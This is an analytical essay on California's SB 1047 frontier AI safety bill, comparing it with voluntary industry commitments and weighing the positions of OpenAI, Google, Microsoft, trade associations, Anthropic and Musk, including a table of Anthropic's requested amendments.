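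Wiener's claim that the bill codified existing commitments is largely true of the practices in the first four rows. Companies that intended to keep their commitments would have been testing models, publishing plans, securing weights and setting limits on release anyway. The claim is much weaker for the rest of the table, and it is false of enforcement, because neither set of commitments let anyone outside a company rule that it had broken them and penalize it.

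A developer that skipped a promised test to beat a competitor to market would face only criticism under the Seoul commitments, while SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general sue.

A company that has promised to follow a safety protocol can't easily object to a legal duty to follow it without casting doubt on the promise. If it already planned to follow the protocol, it would lose little by accepting the duty. Anthropic accepted a version of this duty in its July letter, where it proposed letting the state act against a developer that failed to implement its plan or made false statements about it.

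Companies had better grounds to object to outside judgement of the plan itself. The Seoul commitments let each developer decide what level of risk was intolerable, but under SB 1047 a court could have found a developer's framework too weak even if the developer had followed it faithfully. No signatory had agreed to that kind of review, and a company could sincerely support the Seoul commitments while opposing it.

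In 2023, Amodei asked for the government to set standards that models had to pass. A year later, Anthropic wanted the state to let each developer decide what its safety plan contained until a catastrophe occurred, because best practices were still too uncertain. Amodei had already described the science as immature in 2023, so that uncertainty can't by itself explain the change. Anthropic's difficulties in applying its own policy might explain part of it, and so might the choice of regulator. Amodei had proposed an established federal measurement agency, while the July draft relied on a new state agency.

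In 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's office again said that a bill would codify developers' commitments, this time about SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047. The claim was more accurate for SB 53 because, according to the office's *What They Are Saying*, that bill created no new liability for harms caused by AI.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

Voluntary promises were already in doubt before the legislature voted. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of four leading developers had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access to unreleased models they had agreed to provide, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

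OpenAI attracted the most criticism. In a letter of 8 August 2024 (U.S. Senate, 2024), members of Congress asked Altman about press reports that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 before OpenAI's safety board approved it. The reported test came before the White House commitments, so it broke an internal procedure but no public promise. They also quoted a former employee who described the safety work on GPT-4o, released in May 2024, as "rushed and not very solid". OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. It dropped those terms in May 2024, after the press reported them. The White House and Seoul commitments had not ruled out such terms, which is a fairly strong argument for the bill's whistleblower provisions.

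Most of the large developers met the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first ones in February 2025. That month xAI published only a draft that applied to future models, and said it would finish the document within three months. xAI took six months, and released its Grok 4 model in the meantime.

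Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety report about three weeks later. The White House commitments required a report on every significant release but set no deadline, so Google could argue that it had complied. But a report published weeks after the public starts using a model is much less useful as a check on the decision to release it.

OpenAI and Anthropic also loosened their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard to exclude some threats from insiders, about a week before it released the first model covered by that standard. In February 2026 it went further and dropped its promise that, whatever its competitors did, it would stop training whenever its safeguards fell short.

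These changes don't clearly violate the Seoul commitments, which let companies revise their approach if they explained why. But a promise to stop at a threshold is worth much less if the company can move the threshold as a model approaches it. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's 2026 revision reflect the same worry, that a developer that stops alone will fall behind. A law that binds every developer reduces that worry, at least within its jurisdiction.

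SB 1047 would have let companies revise their plans too, but the attorney general could have argued that a weakened plan no longer met the standard of reasonable care. That argument would have been harder to win if several developers had weakened their plans together, because the bill called for comparing a developer with its peers.

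## Why did OpenAI, Google and Microsoft oppose the bill?

OpenAI argued mainly that the federal government, not California, should regulate frontier models. Google warned that the bill would make California a bad place to develop AI, and Microsoft campaigned against it less publicly. Trade associations made most of the specific complaints about liability, cost and drafting, several of which got the bill's final text wrong.

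### OpenAI's letter

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on 21 August 2024, a week before the Assembly voted. By then OpenAI had been in contact with Wiener's staff for several months (OpenAI, 2024). Kwon supported the bill's goal of safe development and "the intent behind some of its provisions", but he opposed the bill unconditionally.

He argued that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, so the federal government should manage them. It also has the expertise, in bodies such as the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies, and NIST with its new testing body, the US AI Safety Institute. In his view, California would spread that expertise too thinly if it competed with them for a small pool of specialists.

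Kwon also argued on economic grounds that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, while a single set of federal rules would give developers certainty and help the United States stay ahead of China. He concluded that states should keep to narrower subjects, such as bias in hiring, deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), and the building of data centres and power plants.

In his letter to Wiener, Kwon objected specifically to the Board of Frontier Models and to enforcement by the attorney general, both of which concern who would apply the rules. He didn't ask Wiener to remove or soften any of the duties on developers, so the letter doesn't show which duties OpenAI would have accepted from a different government.

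Kwon also predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. He cited a 7 August letter from Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in the state. In the letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, Lofgren also noted that Meta had recently decided not to release some advanced models in Europe because of the rules there. Kwon left out this example, which is some evidence that companies withhold products from strict jurisdictions, but not that they move their offices. Wiener had disputed several of Lofgren's claims in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), ten days before Kwon quoted her.

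Kwon closed by comparing AI to the telephone and the internet, which he said the federal government primarily regulates. The comparison gives his argument little support, because state utility commissions have regulated local telephone service for about a century, and California's 2018 privacy law governs much of what internet companies do with personal data.

### How good is the federal argument?

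The argument for federal regulation is better than Kwon made it sound. Much of what a tester needs to know about nuclear weapons is classified, so a federal agency can check a model for that knowledge far more thoroughly than a state board or a private auditor can. A developer also trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere, so a court order that delayed a release in California might well delay it in Ohio, whose voters had no say. And if several states passed such laws, a developer might have to deal with several sets of thresholds, audits and deadlines for one model without making it any safer.

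The burden of a patchwork of state laws depends on whether the laws conflict. If California required an incident report within 72 hours and another state required one within 24, a developer could comply by sending both reports within 24 hours. It would be in serious difficulty only if one state required something that another prohibited. In August 2024 the patchwork was also still hypothetical for frontier safety, though New York's legislature passed a bill on the subject the following year.

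States can also regulate matters that affect national security. California, along with federal agencies, regulates plants that store dangerous chemicals, even though sabotage at one could kill many people.

Most importantly, Congress could have overridden SB 1047 at any time, because federal law can preempt state law on the same subject. The choice in August 2024 was therefore between a state law that Congress could replace and no comprehensive safety law until Congress acted. OpenAI's best reply would be that a bad state law can do years of damage before Congress replaces it. But OpenAI would then have to show that the law was bad, and Kwon had not criticised its requirements.

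He argued instead that the federal government was already acting, which was partly true. As SIIA (2024), a software trade association, explained in a coalition letter that May, President Biden's executive order required developers of models that posed a serious risk to national security to notify the government when training them and to share the results of safety tests. The order's reporting rule used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047. But the order didn't bar a developer from releasing a model that failed those tests, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

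Kwon wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" the executive order and that the order included voluntary commitments. Companies don't sign executive orders, and he seems to have confused this one with the White House commitments, which the companies had made three months before Biden issued the order.

Kwon also named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. One would give the AI Safety Institute formal backing, one would widen access to computing power and other research resources, and one would fund AI education. As Kwon described them, none would require a developer to test a model or hold it back. He didn't mention the federal licensing agency that Altman had requested in 2023, which would have been a much stricter measure. Altman's testimony shows that OpenAI preferred federal regulation before SB 1047 was introduced, so the company didn't invent that preference to defeat the bill.

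If SB 1047 had been a federal bill with the same duties, with the Justice Department in place of California's attorney general and the AI Safety Institute in place of the state board, Kwon's objections about expertise, national security and a patchwork of state laws would not have applied. If those were OpenAI's full reasons, the company should have supported such a bill. Kwon's letter would have been much more convincing if it had said so. His silence doesn't prove that OpenAI would have opposed a federal version, and what the company later sought in Washington is better evidence of whether it would have.

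OpenAI's record in Sacramento is mixed. In the same month it supported AB 3211, a California bill requiring labels on AI-generated content. That fits Kwon's list, since the labels were meant partly to expose deepfakes, but it also shows that OpenAI could accept a state rule affecting products sold nationwide. Hiring bias was also on his list, yet KQED named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the industry opponents who lobbied on Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill against discriminatory uses of AI. A Senate committee narrowed that bill to employment, and Bauer-Kahan then withdrew it. OpenAI may have had good objections to her text, but it is awkward for a company to tell states to work on hiring bias if it also lobbies against the main bill on the subject.

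### Replies from Wiener and two former employees

Wiener answered Kwon the same day in a press release, covered in PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He said that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly true, although Kwon had objected to the attorney general's role and to the board. Wiener also said that OpenAI acknowledged the core provisions as "reasonable and implementable". That overstated Kwon's position, since he had endorsed only the bill's goal and the intent behind some of its provisions.

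Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue, but he doubted that it would. He said that by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its privacy law, and Californians would have no protection for their data. He had also cited that law when he answered the prediction that companies would leave over SB 1047. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reports that he told startup founders in July that the privacy law's opponents had predicted an exodus too, and that it "did not happen". The privacy law is a useful but imperfect precedent, because it doesn't expose a company to damages for a catastrophe.

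A day after Kwon's letter, two former OpenAI employees wrote to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. William Saunders had worked on OpenAI's technical staff and Daniel Kokotajlo on policy. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) said they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely, and that its opposition to the bill left them "disappointed but not surprised".

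Much of the letter concerns OpenAI's conduct, including the early test of GPT-4 in India and the restrictive exit agreements. It also describes a major security breach and the dismissal of a colleague, in part for raising security concerns. These incidents are a reason to doubt voluntary promises, but they don't show that California should be the one to replace those promises with law.

The two men also replied to Kwon's argument directly:

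- The federal efforts he cited didn't protect whistleblowers or prevent a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe.
- Congressional leaders had said they were unwilling to pass meaningful AI regulation, and if they changed their minds, a federal law could preempt California's.
- OpenAI had made a similar threat to leave over the European Union's AI Act, and hadn't left.
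- The bill covered any developer doing business in California, so a company couldn't escape it by moving.

The last point is the most damaging to Kwon's prediction. A developer could escape the bill by giving up its Californian customers, but moving its engineers to Texas would not exempt it if it kept selling in California.

Saunders and Kokotajlo concluded that OpenAI's complaints "don't seem in good faith". Their evidence shows that the federal alternatives were weak and that OpenAI probably knew it. Bad faith is harder to establish, because a company can know that Congress is slow and still sincerely believe that separate rules in fifty states would be worse. Their stronger argument was the comparison with Anthropic, which had asked for specific changes and then reassessed the bill when it got some of them. OpenAI responded that the letter mischaracterised its position.

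Kokotajlo was probably wrong when he told CalMatters that SB 1047 would have prevented the unapproved test in India or led an employee to report it promptly. GPT-4 was well below the bill's compute threshold, so the duty to follow a safety protocol wouldn't have applied to it. The whistleblower protections covered smaller models, but only if an employee reasonably believed that the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and few people thought that of GPT-4. The bill would have helped if the test had involved a larger model.

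### Google and Microsoft

Google registered as "oppose unless amended" and still opposed the bill after the August rewrite. Google claimed in a letter to lawmakers, reported by The Markup, that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment".

One comparison is the European Union's AI Act, which took effect on 1 August 2024, with duties for developers of general-purpose models to follow in stages. Its compute threshold for the strictest of those duties is a tenth of SB 1047's. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $307 billion in 2023, so its maximum fine would be around $9 billion. SB 1047's cap for a first violation was $15 million in the worked example above. Google's claim therefore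 looks wrong on fines. It is more plausible on damages, which the bill didn't cap, and on the attorney general's power to ask a court to stop a release.

Microsoft also sent lawmakers a lengthy letter, but its objections attracted much less attention than Google's. Unlike OpenAI, both companies rent out large computing clusters and would have had to run the bill's customer checks. This may have influenced their opposition, but the checks can't have been a large part of the bill's cost to them. Very few customers buy enough compute to train a covered model, and a cloud company has good reason to know already who they are.

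The Markup also noticed that Google, Microsoft and Meta said little in their letters about the whistleblower protections, and Kwon didn't discuss them. The companies had not promised such protections before. They may have found them acceptable, or they may only have avoided the subject because arguing against whistleblowers in public would have looked terrible.

### The trade associations

Trade associations had opposed the bill for months before OpenAI wrote its letter. The California Chamber of Commerce sent a coalition letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 26 March, before any committee had voted (CalChamber, 2024). The coalition argued that the federal government was dealing with the issue and that SB 1047 would add confusion.

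By the hearing of 18 June, 19 organisations had registered outright opposition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They included the main technology associations, as well as a land title association and a group for companies that supply roadworks equipment. None was a frontier developer, so the list showed broad resistance from Californian business but not the views of the companies that would have to comply.

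Some of the associations' early complaints were justified. In the May letter that SIIA published, the chamber and nine other associations pointed out that the draft counted a model as hazardous even if the danger appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate it. They also objected to the Frontier Model Division, to a certification that developers had to sign under penalty of perjury, and to a shutdown requirement that they thought would deter open-weight releases. By the end of August the legislature had removed the first three of these four provisions and limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled.

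Another of their successful objections made the bill stricter. The chamber called the early exemption for models without hazardous capabilities a catch-22, because a developer had to claim it before training, when the model couldn't yet be tested. It also claimed that this would stop companies from training frontier models. But the exemption was optional, as the associations had acknowledged in May. A developer that couldn't claim it could still train the model under the full set of duties. The committee agreed that the exemption was confusing and deleted it, so every developer of a covered model would have to comply in full.

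The associations didn't soften their position as the bill's text changed. In May they left room for a later law, suggesting that the state wait for NIST to finish its work and then consider safety protocols tied to NIST's standards. But in September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that "there was no fixing this bill".

### Checking the chamber's claims

CalChamber argued against the nearly final bill in a floor alert on 23 August. It asked legislators to imagine a law that made engine designers guarantee that no one could ever misuse their engines. This imaginary law would also hold designers "automatically liable" for any resulting harm, even if the engine had no defect.

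SB 1047 required reasonable care, not a guarantee. The chamber also asked whether it could ever be reasonable to proceed with a model if the developer couldn't eliminate every possibility of critical harm. Under the bill it could, because a model's release was barred only if the risk was unreasonable. The chamber still repeated in its September letter that developers would face liability "regardless of culpability".

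A real concern lay behind the exaggeration. The chamber gave the example of a stranger who fine-tunes a model on weapons data that the original developer never used. The developer could have faced a lawsuit over that if the fine-tuning was small enough. But to win, the state would have had to show that the developer had failed in some way, for instance by never testing whether such fine-tuning was easy and effective. A developer that had run the tests, found little added danger and kept the records would have had a good defence.

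The chamber's claim about phishing is misleading for a different reason. It leaves out the threshold that separates ordinary scams from the harms in the bill. The chamber told legislators that the definition of critical harm was so broad that it included "automated phishing campaigns", which use fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. The definition doesn't mention phishing. A campaign could have qualified if a model ran it with limited human oversight and it caused at least $500 million of damage, which would take half a million victims at $1,000 each. A phishing attack could also have been the first step in a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, but the same casualty or damage threshold would have applied.

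The chamber left out a small point in its favor. The June draft covered autonomous conduct by a model only if it amounted to a serious or violent felony, and California's lists of those crimes leave out most fraud. The final text, in August, extended this to any crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence, which made the bill more likely to cover a huge automated fraud.

One of the chamber's objections quoted wording that was no longer in the bill. It complained that cloud companies would have to predict whether a customer intended to use a cluster "to deploy a covered model", but the Assembly committee had replaced "deploy" with "train" in June. The quotation was accurate when it appeared in the May letter, and the chamber seems to have copied it without checking. The difference matters to cloud companies because far more customers run large models than train them.

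The chamber's appeal to its members' White House commitments is also a weak argument against regulation, because the companies meant those commitments to last only until regulation arrived. The chamber also cited new draft guidance from the AI Safety Institute as proof that the federal government was acting, but developers could ignore that guidance. Finally, it warned of high compliance costs, which is hard to reconcile with its members already doing most of the work. It could fairly reply that the extra cost would come more from lawyers and auditors than from safety tests.

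### Whose views were these?

In a joint letter urging Newsom to veto the bill, NetChoice (2024), an association of internet companies, and its co-signers called the catastrophic harms the bill targeted "theoretical" and pointed out that nobody had yet used the kind of model it covered to cause mass casualties. They also cited research concluding that language models can't learn new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. That research was irrelevant, because a person can misuse a model that can't learn by itself. The associations' member companies did not necessarily share all of these views.

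Google was a member of NetChoice, but it had promised at the White House to test whether its models could help with biological and chemical weapons, and had published a framework for doing so that May. Google very likely disagreed with NetChoice about whether these harms were worth preparing for, since otherwise it was running an expensive testing programme for dangers it considered imaginary. Kwon also treated these harms as serious enough to need the National Security Council's attention.

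The associations didn't agree on a position. BSA (2024), a business software association whose members include Microsoft, wrote separately to the Assembly committee in June and registered as "oppose unless amended", while the chamber's coalition opposed the bill outright. An association often has hundreds of members, most of whom will never train a frontier model, and its staff may settle on a position without asking each of them. A company that disagrees can say so publicly, but it may decide to avoid the dispute. Membership is therefore weak evidence of what a developer believed, and a letter in the company's own name is much better evidence.

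## Which developers supported the bill, and on what terms?

Among the large developers, only Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 in return for stated changes. It got about half of them, then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not ask him to sign it. Elon Musk, who ran xAI, endorsed the bill five days later. In September, about 120 current and former employees of leading developers backed it, including some from companies that opposed it.

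### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic sent its letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. This was the last committee to hear the bill before the Assembly voted. Hank Dempsey, the company's state and local policy lead, wrote that "Anthropic does not support SB 1047 in its current form". But he agreed with the bill's sponsors that AI systems would probably become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future and that companies lacked adequate incentives to prevent it.

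Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", the idea that every frontier developer should have a safety and security protocol (SSP), tell the public the truth about it, and have a reason to make it work. It wanted to remove most of the rest, above all pre-harm enforcement. The July draft required an SSP to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer wouldn't produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it let the attorney general seek a penalty over an inadequate SSP even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic argued that safety research was too young for anyone to be sure which precautions worked, so the state might enforce the wrong ones.

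It proposed deterrence instead. Developers would choose their own precautions and pay if those precautions failed:

- A developer would have to write and publish an SSP, but the state would have no say in its contents.
- Before any harm occurred, the state could act against a developer that had no SSP, didn't follow the one it had, or made materially false statements about it. It could also act if a catastrophe was imminent.
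- If a catastrophe occurred and a weakness in the SSP had materially contributed to it, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

Anthropic defended shared liability by contrasting a model with a laptop. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, no court blames the manufacturer, which had no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can train a model to refuse to help. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate how people might misuse their models and to take reasonable measures against it. The California Chamber of Commerce's comparison with engine designers implied nearly the opposite.

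Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which spent $150 million on compute, had an SSP that included no test of whether the model can attack a power grid. Under the July draft, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to $15 million for that omission once penalties took effect in 2026. Under Anthropic's version, the state could not have acted on the omission until a catastrophe was imminent. But if criminals then used the model to black out a city, the missing test would have counted against the developer in court. The final bill fell between the two, allowing an early injunction but not an early penalty.

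The best argument for deterrence is that developers know their models better than any agency does. An official test can go out of date within months, and a company that has passed it may not look for other dangers. Expecting to pay damages gives a company a reason to look for any danger, whether or not a test covers it.

The July draft was less prescriptive than Anthropic implied, because it left developers to write their own tests. Anthropic mostly worried about what the Frontier Model Division might do later. The draft directed the division to issue guidance and standards, including more specific requirements for the developers' duties, and developers would have had to consider them.

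Deterrence also has a weakness that Anthropic presented as an advantage. It wrote that honest sceptics of catastrophic risk could choose not to guard against it, "though they do so at their own peril". But the public would also have been at risk. A developer that considered AI-assisted biological weapons a fantasy could have published an SSP that ignored them, and the state couldn't have acted until an attack was imminent or had already happened.

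For liability, Anthropic proposed judging an SSP after a catastrophe against "best practices or relevant standards", but it also argued that best practices didn't exist yet. It expected them to emerge as developers published their plans and learned from each other. That could well happen if several companies published detailed plans, but a court judging a catastrophe in the first year or two would have had little to compare the SSP with.

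### What changed in August

Anthropic followed its general proposal with a detailed list of changes. The table compares that list with the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) as it stood on 3 July and as enrolled at the end of August.

| Change Anthropic requested | Made? | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or ignored SSPs, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Partly | Penalties need harm or an imminent threat; injunctions are available for any violation |
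| Count the quality of the SSP when judging reasonable care | Yes | It is one of four factors |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Partly | The division is gone, but the Government Operations Agency has three of its powers |
| Drop the rule on uniform prices for models and cloud compute | Yes | No pricing rule |
| Drop cloud companies' customer checks | No | The checks remain, with much lower penalties |
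| Protect whistleblowers only if they report false statements or a failure to follow the SSP | No | Protection extends to reports of unreasonable risk, even if the company broke no law |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Partly | Contractors don't need their own reporting channels, but still can't silence or punish staff |
| Expect less precise and repeatable testing plans | Partly | Developers record specific tests before release, not before training; outsiders must still be able to repeat them |
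| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before the required assessment | Yes | An exception covers "reasonable evaluation" |
| Remove criminal penalties | Yes | No perjury clause |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from critical harm | No | The only exception is for duties that strictly conflict with a federal contract |
| Delete the open-ended category of critical harm | No | "Other grave harms" of comparable severity remain |
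| Have developers publish a redacted SSP and keep a copy for five years | Yes | Developers do both, and the attorney general can demand the full version |
| Treat a fine-tune as a new model only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Partly | A $10 million minimum, with no 10% rule |
| Let courts order a developer to secure a model's weights, but not to delete them | Partly | No mention of either |
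| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | No | 72 hours |

Five of the sixteen requests succeeded completely, six succeeded in part and five failed. This fits Anthropic's description of the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". But this count weights every request equally, and Anthropic did better on the points it had stressed most, which were penalties before harm and the Frontier Model Division.

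Anthropic wasn't the only one asking for the amendments, though news reports gave it much of the credit. In May, the chamber and its allies had objected to the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause. Many critics doubted the division would have the expertise to regulate such a fast-moving technology, according to Maginative. Calvin says the pricing rule was removed because of feedback from start-ups as well as larger companies, and describes the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning as a protection for open-source developers. Wiener credited conversations with AI developers, start-ups and academics. In a statement carried by TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, he also said the amendments "do not reflect 100% of the changes requested by Anthropic".

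Anthropic's influence is easier to see in how the bill treats reasonable care. Under the July draft, the Frontier Model Division would have proposed jury instructions for judging a developer's safety and security protocol. In August the drafters put similar factors into the bill itself, as Anthropic had asked. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout, so a court would consider whether the developer had behaved sensibly rather than how much confidence its plan provided.

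### Where the bill became stricter

Some of the August amendments made the bill stricter for developers. They moved the start of yearly audits from 2028 to 2026. Under the July draft, the Frontier Model Division would only have issued guidance on how to conduct audits, but the final bill required the Government Operations Agency to write binding rules. The July draft also required developers to send their SSPs to the division, but not to publish them. The final bill required them to publish redacted versions of both their SSPs and their audit reports. Anthropic had asked for the requirement to publish SSPs.

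The August amendments also swapped the conditions for injunctions and penalties. In the July draft, a court could restrict a model only if it had already caused harm or posed an imminent threat, but the attorney general could seek a penalty for any violation. After the amendments, penalties required harm or an imminent threat and injunctions didn't. The new text no longer explicitly mentioned orders to shut down or delete a model. Calvin describes the change as a simplification that brought the bill closer to existing California law. The practical difference might therefore have been small, but the amended text let the attorney general intervene before a model caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

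Under the amended bill, the attorney general lost only the power to seek a penalty before a catastrophe, a point some press coverage missed. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, though it also reported that the state could still ask a company to stop a dangerous operation.

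### The letter to Newsom

When the committee passed the amended bill on 15 August, Anthropic said only that it would review the new wording once it was available, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Six days later, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) called the bill "substantially improved, to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though Amodei added that the company was "not certain of this".

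Amodei saw three main benefits in the bill. First, it would make every large developer adopt a safety and security protocol and be honest about it, when some companies had no such plan and others had been vague about theirs. Second, it would clarify that a developer could share responsibility for foreseeable misuse of its models, and link that responsibility to the quality of its protocol. Third, it would push companies to spend more on safety research. Amodei still thought the science of AI safety was too young for detailed rules, but he now also saw that as a reason to make companies develop it.

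His remaining concerns were mostly about who would apply the law. He worried that the Government Operations Agency could use its binding rules for auditors to restore some of the Frontier Model Division's influence. He also worried that auditors would have to assess whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a vague standard that might distract them from the most important safety measures. He called the power to seek injunctions "a vector for overreach", and repeated the company's objections to the cloud checks, the 72-hour deadline and the whistleblower rules. But he thought these burdens were "likely to be manageable" if the state applied the law judiciously.

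Amodei and Jason Kwon of OpenAI, writing on the same day, both thought that national security risks might in principle belong at the federal level. Kwon concluded that California should leave them alone, but Amodei feared that "Congressional action simply will not occur in the necessary window of time", since he expected serious misuse to become possible in perhaps one to three years. He also suggested that California could make up for its lack of expertise by drawing on guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute.

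Amodei wrote in the letter that, whether or not Newsom signed SB 1047, any future law should require developers to be open about their safety practices, impose real consequences if those practices fail, and avoid burdens that don't reduce risk. He warned that if the law required only openness, a company could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face at most public disapproval. He was willing to consider imposing consequences through liability, insurance rules or private regulators with a stake in preventing catastrophes. He thought more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years.

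In the letter, Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. CalMatters nevertheless listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters, and the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account of the campaign relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, said that the company "dithered" and then "ultimately came out in support". A more accurate description is that Anthropic assessed the bill favourably. The difference mattered because Newsom would have to sign the bill over the objections of OpenAI, Google and Meta, and a list of pros and cons gave him less political cover than a plain request would have.

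### Did Anthropic help the bill or weaken it?

The former OpenAI employees Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) took the favourable view of Anthropic, although they disagreed with some of its requests. Anthropic had named its objections and then reassessed the bill, roughly as a company would if its objections were sincere. In July it had promised its support only if Wiener made every change it requested, and said that it "may or may not" support the bill if he made some of them. It got about half, so it could have kept withholding its approval without breaking its word.

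No other large opponent changed its position. Meta had told the Los Angeles Times that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", and declined to discuss the amendments. The industry groups that urged Newsom to veto the bill still considered it "fundamentally flawed and mistargeted" after the changes, according to *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California's AI safety bill* by the R Street Institute, which was one of those groups.

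Critics of Anthropic could point to what the bill lost through amendment. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog accepted that the bill's framework was intact, but said the changes Anthropic had recommended included "loosening legal liability". Ari Kagan, a co-founder of the AI company Momentum who campaigned for the bill, told CalMatters that losing the Frontier Model Division weakened the bill, though he still wanted it to pass. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who opposed the bill, called the amendments "more about optics than substance". He thought they would appease a couple of leading companies but do little for universities and open-source developers.

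Anthropic's requests also suited its own business. It already had a published safety policy, so a duty to publish one would have added very little work for it, while Meta, Microsoft and xAI would have had to write theirs. A court comparing SSPs would probably have viewed favorably the company that had worked on its policy longest. Under Anthropic's version, the state would have had no say in what that policy contained.

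But self-interest of this kind can't explain why Anthropic came round to the bill and others didn't. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had safety frameworks, so they would have had much the same advantage over Meta, but OpenAI and Google still opposed the bill. Astral Codex Ten notes that the opposition of three of the biggest AI companies is hard to square with some opponents' claim that SB 1047 was an attempt by big AI companies to burden their competitors.

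Several of Anthropic's requests deserve more criticism than its overall position. Its whistleblower proposal would have protected an employee who reported that the company was ignoring its SSP, but not one who reported that the SSP itself was dangerously weak. Since Anthropic also wanted developers to decide what their SSPs contained, a company could have narrowed its employees' protection by promising less in its SSP. Anthropic said it feared "spurious" reports that leaked intellectual property. That concern is reasonable for disclosures to the press, but much less so for the reports this bill protected, which went to the attorney general and the Labor Commissioner.

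Anthropic's request for 15 days to report an incident is easier to defend. The company argued, from its experience of releasing models, that a three-day deadline would distract the people dealing with the problem. But European data protection law also gives companies three days to report a breach of personal data, and an incident under SB 1047 could be far more serious. If thieves had copied the weights of a dangerous model, the state would have wanted to know well within 15 days. A short first notice followed by a full report would have met most of Anthropic's objection, but the company didn't suggest this.

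Anthropic overstated the case when it wrote that the bill's customer checks for cloud companies duplicated "existing federal requirements". The Commerce Department had only proposed such rules, in January 2024, and they mainly concerned foreign customers. Amazon and Google, which would have had to carry out California's checks, were large investors in Anthropic. Nothing in the letter shows that they influenced the request, but anyone suspicious of the trade associations' claims about cloud computing has as much reason to be suspicious of Anthropic's.

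At least one of Anthropic's requests was slightly against its own interest. Under the 10% rule it requested, someone who spent $50 million fine-tuning a model that had cost $1 billion would not have created a new covered model, so the original developer would have remained responsible for the result. Under the final bill, responsibility could have passed to the fine-tuner. The rule would have added little burden for Anthropic, though, because it doesn't release its weights and can control who fine-tunes its models.

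The criticism that Anthropic acted late is fair. The company may have raised its concerns privately before 23 July, but it sent its formal letter when only the Appropriations Committee and the final votes remained. Amodei blamed the bill's supporters, saying they had underrated the problem of unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process".

It is unclear whether the amendments helped the bill politically. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that some of them might make it more likely to pass. The Assembly passed the amended bill with 48 votes, seven more than it needed, but the Senate approved it by a much narrower margin than it had given the stricter version in May. The opposition was far better organised by August, so the May vote is weak evidence of how the original text would have fared then. Newsom vetoed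 the weakened bill.

The favourable reading explains more of what Anthropic did, mainly because the company changed its position after winning only part of what it wanted. Its letters are good evidence that it would accept liability for a catastrophe and a binding duty to have a safety and security protocol and follow it, but didn't want the state to judge the protocol's contents in advance. These terms were considerably weaker than what Amodei had asked Congress for in 2023.

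### Musk and xAI

Musk endorsed the bill in a post on X on 26 August, two days before the Assembly voted. He called the decision a "tough call" (Ghaffary, 2024) but said that California should probably pass the bill. He added that he had argued for more than twenty years that AI should be regulated like any other technology that might endanger the public.

Musk's endorsement surprised people because he usually opposes regulation, especially by Californian Democrats. Astral Codex Ten described him as the ideal person to answer the charge that the bill was an attack on progress. He also stood to bear some of the compliance costs, because his company xAI was building one of the world's largest computing clusters, in Memphis, Tennessee, and could expect its next models to pass the bill's thresholds.

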